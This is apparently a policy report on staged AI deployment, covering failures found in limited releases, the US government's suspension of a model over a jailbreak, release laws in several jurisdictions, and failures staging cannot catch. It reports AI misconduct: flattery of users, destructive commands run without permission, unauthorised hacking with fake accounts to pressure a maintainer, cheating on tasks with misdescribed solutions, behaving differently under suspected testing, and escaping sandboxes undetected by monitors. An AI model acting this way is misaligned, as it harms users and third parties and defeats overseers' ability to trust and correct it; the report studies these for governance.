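| Bing Chat: similar replies from Sydney | Users in India, from late 2020 | Visible but not acted on | Adjusted its models, then opened the preview with the fault |
| AI Overviews: invented details | US volunteers, one year | Visible but not acted on | Released the feature |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Expert testers and a small share of users, length unpublished | Visible but not acted on | Released the update, then withdrew it within days |
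| AI Overviews: jokes presented as fact | US volunteers, one year | Missed | Made more than a dozen changes after release |
| GPT-4o: possible harm to vulnerable users | Expert testers and a small share of users, length unpublished | Missed | Changed later models and began searching for signs of distress |

GPT-2, Claude for Chrome and Mythos Preview are not in the table because their developers published no clear case of the model itself failing during the limited release. That may mean little went wrong, or that nobody outside the companies heard about it.

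The cases firmly support the first premise, that some failures escape testing, because AI Overviews and GPT-4o had both passed extensive checks. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the limited releases that ended without trouble. The evidence for the second premise, that enough failures appear within a limited stage, is encouraging but too selective to give a percentage. Five of the seven failures were visible to somebody before the wider release, but two of those five were the same fault in different versions of Microsoft's chatbot.

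The third premise, that people will notice and report failures, held up well when the behaviour was strange enough to share. Users and journalists exposed much of this behaviour, often by posting screenshots. A slowly growing dependence on a chatbot is less likely to be exposed this way, and the most serious possible harms of GPT-4o took months to emerge.

The fourth premise, that bad findings lead to action, looks the weakest. Three of the five visible failures still reached more users. Developers acted within days once a fault embarrassed them publicly, but less prominent warnings from testers, a forum user and a business partner did not stop a launch. This is a reason to give someone other than the product team the power to hold a release.

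Hindsight may make those warnings look more reliable than they were. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If its expert testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their doubts in April 2025 would have been a poor reason to stop that month's update. To find out how well such doubts predict problems, a developer would have to record every tester's verdict before each launch, including those that went well, and compare the verdicts with what users later experienced.

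## What governments have required of AI developers so far

In the releases described above, only the developers could decide whether to widen access. In June 2026 the US government took over that decision for two new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had no statute on staged deployment, so it used export controls against one company and made a request to the other. Other governments and two American states have passed laws about releasing AI models, but none of the main laws requires staged deployment.

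### Executive Order 14409

American officials already tested some AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to the companies' major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the government also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Concern about hacking had grown since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

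On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer would first ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide this with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, meaning the model's skill at attacking or defending computer systems. The developer would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it would choose together with officials, and later to the public.

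Under the order, access passes from the government to partners to the public, as in staged deployment. But the order doesn't set a length for the partner stage, specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or give anyone the power to hold back a release. As in Project Glasswing, partners get early access to secure their own systems rather than to look for faults in the model.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The Congressional Research Service said that under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to identify the risks.

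### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The Miami Herald reports, citing a person close to Anthropic, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export controls. The company could no longer offer them outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

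The government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so what is known of its reasons comes mostly from an unnamed official. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), this official says that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that this alarmed the administration about possible national security risks. The official adds that the administration sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. This does not necessarily contradict the report of an earlier approval, because officials may have changed their minds when they heard about the claimed jailbreak.

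Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. When it tested the same tasks on several weaker models, including some from other companies, many could identify the same software weaknesses, and all could reproduce the report's one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also objected that the government had imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak worked on it.

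Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. If the claim is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing what the report described, because they could use other models. Officials may have worried that the same approach would unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from "universal" ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and said nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials had reason to doubt this.

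The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's response therefore left users without Fable 5 for 19 days and then with a somewhat less useful version.

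The case partly supports the fourth premise, that a finding leads to action, since the government acted within three days of the release. But Fable 5 had no limited-release stage. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* quotes Anthropic's complaint that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of users. A two-week preview would have made the same pause much less disruptive. The preview might also have revealed the bypass sooner, because Amazon, a Glasswing partner, could have tested Fable 5's safeguards before the public had the model.

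Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone could turn them into a real attack
- how easily others could discover them

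According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A published scale like this would be useful for any gate, though companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to set the scale.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the US government's request, it instead began that day with what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government testing. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

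OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, but it accepted the preview as the quickest route to a broad release. The objection is partly persuasive for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing security weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, delay would hold back defenders more than attackers, at least until attackers got something comparable.

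OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the preview and a final version at general release. Comparing the two gives the best public indication of what happened in between.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general release |
| Cyber safeguards, in the card's summary | The most robust so far | Block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards |
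| Outside attempts to break the safeguards | A brief mention of external testers | Results from four private teams and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Share of high-risk cyber cases that the monitoring system caught in OpenAI's tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Extra cyber access for vetted professionals | After an identity check | Also requires stronger account security, with new limits for high-risk organisations and places |

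The main known change is therefore stricter blocking. Because this also stopped some harmless requests, OpenAI let users retry them on a less capable model. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* says it remained unclear whether the model itself had changed, and that OpenAI did not respond to Nextgov's questions.

The most important new findings came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI's own automated search had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and its fixes had reduced the success rate of the best attack it found from 10% to zero, but outside testers still found other attacks that worked. This is good evidence for the first premise,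 that a developer's own tests miss some failures.

AISI's testers did not need a preview to find these jailbreaks, because they had special access to the safeguards, including the monitoring system's reasoning. The four private teams had started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. Postponing general release gave those teams more time, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. But OpenAI credits no finding to the preview partners in its account of the safeguards. It had hoped to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still work normally, and the retry option may have come from preview feedback, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

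OpenAI worked on the jailbreaks AISI had reported and then released GPT-5.6, although AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a bypass its developer called narrow, then less than four weeks later approved GPT-5.6, in which testers had repeatedly found broad ones. These decisions are hard to reconcile, though officials may have had good reasons, such as a difference between the two models' abilities or confidence in OpenAI's fixes. But a developer preparing for the next review could not tell from the two decisions what it had to show.

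### The framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to The Next Web, the framework is unclassified but not public, and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

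Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible. During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

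These conditions make sense for protecting a dangerous model from theft, but they mean that hardly anyone uses it during the review, so the government can run tests but can't see how the model behaves in ordinary use. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but leaves less time to fix any problems the tests find.

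The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This is a strange gap for a scheme meant to catch dangerous capabilities. An open model cannot be recalled once it is released, so checking it beforehand matters more than checking a closed model with the same abilities.

Critics with differing politics have also attacked the secrecy. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for publication. The government could reasonably keep the benchmark questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long they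 have, or how a company can challenge it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was uncertain. After the November elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm WilmerHale, predicted more congressional oversight in the coming year. The proposals already available to Congress include a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with provisions on transparency and security testing, both mentioned by the Congressional Research Service. In June, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision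 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Whether the American process is a mandate

The arrangement is voluntary on paper, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of politics. The sequence of events supports them. Anthropic reportedly refused a request to pause and had its model suspended for 19 days. Two weeks after that suspension began, OpenAI received a request, complied, and opened full access only after the government approved. Google also gave the government early access to a cyber model in July.

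Refusing a preview has become risky enough for the largest American developers that the process works much like a requirement. It is still a poor substitute for a legal mandate, because companies can't know in advance which models need a preview or what would bring it to an end. The public can't rely on the process either, since no rule obliges officials to review the next model and a later administration could stop asking for previews.

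The process also focuses mainly on cyber risks. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, and both interventions in June concerned hacking. "National security risks" might also include biological weapons, but probably not the more ordinary ways a model can fail its users. Reviewers would have had no reason to object to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

GPT-5.6 had a failure of this ordinary kind before its release. OpenAI found that it went beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user allowed it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When it couldn't find them, it ran destructive clean-up commands on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI disclosed this tendency when the preview began, but there is no public sign that it affected the government's decision. A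 general mandate to catch failures early would have to cover this kind of behavior.

### Laws in force or on the way

The main laws on AI releases concentrate on documents, testing and incident reports. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main duty before or at release | Main duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
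| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish similar documents | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Track and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Most duties postponed to December 2027 | Show that the system meets the Act's standards | Monitor its performance throughout its life |
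| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Assess safety and register the service | Correct and report illegal content |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models. They must publish a report on a new model by the day they release it, so the law creates no waiting period. Nobody has to approve the report. The law's incident rules concern extreme events, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. They would probably not cover a chatbot that gradually worsened many users' mental health.

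SB 53 could still make some staged releases compulsory, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it has published. If a developer promises in its framework to widen access only after a successful preview, and then breaks that promise, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason not to make the promise. WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against state law.

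New York came closer to requiring a check before release. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, subject to later enforcement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is much shorter than California's. That would help if an early release revealed a fault that could spread quickly.

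The EU's rules go further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. Under this approach, a developer starts with vetted users and widens access based on what monitoring shows. This is very close to staged deployment, but developers may choose other measures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power, backed by fines, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives it a clear legal basis for rollback, whereas American officials had to improvise with export controls.

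The EU AI Act provides something like a first stage for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A developer may test a system in real conditions before putting it on the market. The national authority must approve the test plan, the people involved must normally give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

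This trial is well designed but optional. A company can skip it, complete the required assessment and release the system to every customer at once. It must then collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruptions. But the Act doesn't make wider access depend on the results of this monitoring. General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside these high-risk rules.

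China has the clearest example of compulsory government review before release. A company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it with the authorities. In practice, this rule covers most public chatbots. The review focuses on content, especially political content. Under a national standard, companies should check at least 1,000 answers to test questions and find at least 90% acceptable. Such a test can catch a model that often breaks the rules, but it is far too small to reveal rare failures. Once registered, a service can open to everyone.

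China's internet regulator has also proposed tying safety assessments to the number of users. Its first draft of rules on humanlike companion chatbots, from December 2025, required an assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A company would have to reassess its product after real people had used it, when dependence on the chatbot might have begun to show. But the draft did not cap the number of users until the assessment was complete, so it did not require staged deployment.

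The United Kingdom has no statute on the release of advanced AI models. AISI depends on developers for access and can't delay a launch. Its work on GPT-5.6 shows that a government body can find serious faults without legal powers, but the company decides how to respond.

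## Failures that a limited release cannot show

None of the main laws requires AI developers to release models in stages, and even a well-run, legally required stage would miss some failures, however many people took part. A larger stage makes a rare event more likely to occur, as the earlier calculations showed. But some failures appear only when most of the public has access, when an attacker chooses to act, or after months of use. These failures are the most serious challenge to the second premise, that enough failures appear within a limited stage.

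### What experts expected of staging in 2024

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to their survey in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter completed it. The respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety (including biological and nuclear weapons), and discrimination. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, so their doubts about staged deployment were mostly about what it would achieve. The eight priorities were the measures that stood out in both the ratings and the picks, and staging was not one of them. They included independent audits before release and incident reporting, which 70–91% of respondents considered effective, depending on the risk.

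Several experts worried about scale, patient attackers and false assurance. They also pointed out that staging would not apply to models anyone can download. Some thought staging might also be less useful if the developer planned to publish the weights later. Individual experts mentioned that stages are difficult to define and that early access might create inequality.

Only about six of the survey's respondents worked in industry, where people know most about running releases. The survey predates the limited previews of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 in 2026. Its summary of doubts about staging omits harm inside the developer and models that recognise when they are being tested, both of which have since become pressing.

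### Many copies acting alike

Some harms arise only when many copies of a system do the same thing at once. Imagine an AI agent that trades shares and sells when prices fall. If every trader used it, each 1% fall would trigger enough selling to push prices down another 1.5%. If the agent handles only a share *s* of all trading, the first round of selling adds 1.5*s*%, the next adds (1.5*s*)²%, and so on. As long as 1.5*s* is below 1, an initial fall of 1% therefore grows to

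1 / (1 − 1.5*s*) %.

| Agent's share of trading | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02% |
| 20% | 1.43% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 67% or more | No limit until other traders step in |

A first stage in which the agents handled 1% of trading would look harmless, because nobody could distinguish a fall of 1.02% from one of 1%. Reviewers who examined a single agent's trades would see only a cautious seller. Adding more users from other markets would not reveal the problem either.

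A developer could instead limit the agent's share of each market and widen access in several steps. In this example, a stage at 20% would probably reveal the problem while the damage was still small, whereas a jump from 1% to everyone would not. The developer could also let every trader in one small market use the agent, or give thousands of copies the same news in a simulation and count how many sell. A small market may behave differently from a large one, and a simulation depends on assumptions about how people react, but either test would still be far more informative than a preview with a few users in every market.

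### Attackers who wait

If a limited preview passes without attacks, that may be only because nobody tried. A criminal who finds a way around a new model's safeguards during a preview has good reason to wait for general release, which will bring more victims and make it easier to use the model anonymously. An early attack might also alert the developer. The Claude for Chrome pilot had this weakness because its 1,000 users were hardly worth attacking.

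The developer can pay people to attack the model during the stage. Outside testers of GPT-5.6 found broad ways around its safeguards that OpenAI had missed in its own search. A bug bounty, which rewards anyone who reports a weakness, can draw on many more people. Experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues considered bounties cheap and noted that they had proved useful in cybersecurity. But the experts objected that bounties start after deployment, which may be too late for some risks. Starting the bounty during the stage largely solves that problem. The experts also worried that bounties could teach people how to get around safeguards, so the developer would have to keep reports confidential until it had fixed the weaknesses.

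Suppose ten teams look for weaknesses in a model, and each has a 20% chance of finding any particular one. If they work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one team will find it. But if the model has 100 such weaknesses, the teams will miss about 11, and a criminal needs only one of them. The real number would probably be higher, because teams that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. Paying people to attack the model makes a stage much more useful, but the developer should still expect new attacks each time the release widens and keep the bounty open afterwards.

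### Harms that take months

For slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, the length of a stage matters more than the number of users. If 4% of people became dependent on an old model and 5% on a new one, about 6,700 users in each group would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A large developer could recruit that many people in a day, but would then have to wait for the dependence to develop.

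A model may be superseded before a study of it ends. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares leading models and dates Claude Fable 5 to June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 to the start of September. By early December, Fable 5.2 led the comparison. A six-month study that began with Fable 5 would have ended after Anthropic had released two successors.

Researchers could solve part of this problem by continuing to compare randomly chosen early users with people still waiting, even as the developer updated the model. This would show whether the product as a whole made people more dependent, though not which update was responsible. Several experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues recommended similar comparisons for models already in use. The main weakness is that people on the waiting list can use a competitor's chatbot, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some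 of the harm. Few developers would keep a waiting list open for six months, so they would usually have to widen access before the results arrived and be prepared to restrict it again.

### When one failure is too many

Staged deployment usually works by letting a small number of people be harmed so that a larger number are not. This is indefensible if the first failure could be a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous virus.

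A stage that passes without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that one will not happen later. Suppose the catastrophe happens once in 10 million uses. A stage of a million uses has about a 90% chance of passing without one, and by the rule of three, that result would exclude only rates above about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. After general release, a billion uses would lead to around 100 catastrophes.

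When a limited release cannot show a failure, developers and regulators have to do most of the work before the release begins. One of the eight measures that stood out in the survey was to have an outside body set risk limits, and to stop development or deployment if a model crossed them. Between 51% and 78% of respondents considered this effective, depending on the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly addresses irreversible threats in a separate argument.

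A stage can still help by revealing near misses. If safeguards stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous attempts in the example above, the million uses in the stage would include about 100 blocked attempts. A developer that counted them would learn that it was relying heavily on its safeguards. But near misses and catastrophes may have different causes. Blocked attempts by amateurs, for instance, are weak evidence of what an expert could do with the same model.

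### Changes made after the gate

Approval at a gate is based on the product as it is on one day, but developers keep changing their products. About a month after Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. Either way, if a gate had approved Mythos Preview by name in April, that approval would have covered a noticeably more capable product in May.

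New tools and instructions can matter as much as a new version of the model. A model that gives bad advice in a chat can delete files once a customer connects it to their computer. GPT-4o's flattery came with an update about a year after the model's public release.

If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, a developer that makes twelve updates after the gate has a 22% chance of introducing at least one. A full preview for every update would be slow and would delay urgent repairs. The compromise suggested earlier for driverless cars would also work here. The developer would rerun old conversations with each update, then release it to perhaps 1% of users for a few days, or longer if it adds new tools or greatly improves the system's abilities. Someone would still have to decide which updates need the longer stage, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to understate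 the size of a change to avoid it.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer may find ordinary faults in a model by offering it through its own service before publishing the weights. But users of that service cannot remove the safeguards the way people with the weights can, so the developer should also test versions that experts have deliberately modified before it publishes. Publication cannot be undone, so it should require stronger evidence than any earlier stage of release.

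Downloadable models also limit what staging a closed model can achieve. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers, staging stops helping once a downloadable model has the same ability. Raschka estimates how long that takes by finding the first day a public closed model matched each downloadable model's score on a general index of ability. By this measure, the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

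That figure includes the 29 days after Kimi's developer published its weights. The lag at publication was 64 days, which better indicates how long an ability stays unavailable to the public. Suppose a closed model is ready on day 0 and an equally capable open model will appear on day 64. A 30-day stage keeps the ability from the public throughout. A 100-day stage achieves little more than a 64-day one, because attackers can use the open model for the last 36 days.

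Closed developers' real head start may be longer, since they may have had equally good models in private before releasing them. It also seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of cyber skills. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. If open developers learn from the published outputs of closed models, a limited-release stage might delay them too.

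Even several months may not be enough for repairs. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first seven weeks, maintainers of open-source software would need about eleven months to fix all the serious weaknesses Anthropic had reported to them by then. A law that covered only American developers would not preserve the head start, because the Chinese model would be the first to catch up. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

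These limits apply only to abilities that attackers want. If a closed model flatters its users or deletes their files, finding the fault during a stage is just as useful even when an open competitor exists.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result before release may mean very little. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that it is getting harder to tell what AI agents are doing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that downloadable models such as Kimi K2.6 can also tell when someone is testing them.

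A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals during its own audits and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

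A small experiment suggests that some models may cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

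Real use should ease this problem, because users bring ordinary work and nothing in their requests marks it as a test. For example, signs of suspicion were much more common in OpenAI's simulation of past programming tasks than in the original work. If a model cheats in 34% of tasks when it doesn't expect a test, eight such tasks give a 96% chance of at least one case, but someone still has to notice it. peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for errors by the automatic grader, because the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

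However, a badly designed stage can repeat the problem. Trusted partners who spend their time probing a model resemble testers, and standing instructions that mention a preview would reveal that the release is limited. The model should therefore have the same instructions and tools as the planned public version, and most early users should be people using it for their own work.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to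 accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Suspicion of a test can make a model behave worse as well as better, and the researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real. At the rate in AISI's test, 13 similar runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the problem. But a limited release might never show it if users gave the model no hacking tasks or the public safeguards blocked them.

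Developers also need to be able to detect misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's warning, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, researchers told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, but when it went ahead, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This version had its safeguards switched off, so the figures do not predict what customers would see. They suggest that a release stage with no detected misbehaviour will be weaker evidence of safety for future models than it was for past ones.

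### Harm before any release

A developer's own staff use a new model before anyone outside the company, so it can cause harm before the first public stage begins. In its risk report, Anthropic argues that outside use is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm. If that is right, a law that applies only from release would not cover the more dangerous period. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

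Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had the evidence all along, but its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. The company found it in August, about seven months after it happened, after gathering further records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

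Claude Mythos Preview shows why a short check before internal use may not be enough. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting the model work widely as an agent inside the company, and it assessed the risks in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on connected systems, which are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that control should rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment and continuous monitoring.

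Developers can also use staged deployment inside their own companies. A few employees would use the model first, without giving it access to important systems, and the company would add users and permissions as monitoring results came in. This would not prevent accidents in the earliest tests, which need secure isolation from the internet, but it would give the company a chance to see how the model handles long tasks before thousands of its agents are at work.

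### How likely a stage is to reveal each failure

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measured rates. They assume a stage lasting a month or two, with several thousand outside users and competent monitoring.

| Failure | Chance that the stage reveals it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Common fault visible in one conversation | High | Searching conversations and asking users |
| Many copies acting alike in one market | Low at first, moderate in later stages | Limits on market share, raised in steps |
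| Misuse by attackers who wait | Low, or moderate with paid attackers | A bounty that starts during the stage |
| Emotional dependence and other slow harms | Low | Following early users and a comparison group for months |
| Catastrophe that must not happen once | Very low, and too late if it happens | Strict limits beforehand and counts of near misses |
| Fault introduced by a later update | None at the original gate | A small new stage for each update |
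| Misuse of published weights | Low | Testing modified versions before publication |
| Misbehaviour that stops when the model suspects a test | Moderate, or high if it is common | Ordinary users with real work |
| Harm during the developer's own use | None, because it comes before the stage | Stages that begin with a few employees |

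## Whether a mandate is worth its cost, and how it could be written

A limited release cannot reveal every failure, so a law requiring one has to be justified by the failures it does catch. The fifth premise is that the harm avoided outweighs the losses from delay, and the sixth is that developers would not stage enough of their releases without a law.

### When a stage pays for itself

Let *f* be the chance that a release has a serious failure that testing missed, *d* the chance that the stage detects it, and *a* the chance that detection changes the release. A stage pays if

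*f* × *d* × *a* × (*H* − *h*) > *C*,

where *H* is the harm the failure would do at full release, *h* is the harm it does during the stage, and *C* is the cost of delay. This refines the condition given at the start by subtracting *h*, because a stage does not protect its own users. It also combines into *d* the chance that a failure appears and the chance that someone reports it.

Suppose a new chatbot model will have 100 million users, and one million of them get it during a 30-day stage. If the new model is worth $2 a month more to each user than the old one, making the other 99 million wait costs $198 million. Suppose also that one release in ten has a failure that would do $10 billion of harm at full release and $100 million during the stage. With *d* at 60% and *a* at 50%, the stage prevents an average of $297 million of harm, $99 million more than the delay costs. The table shows this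 net gain, in millions of dollars, for different values of *d* and *a*.

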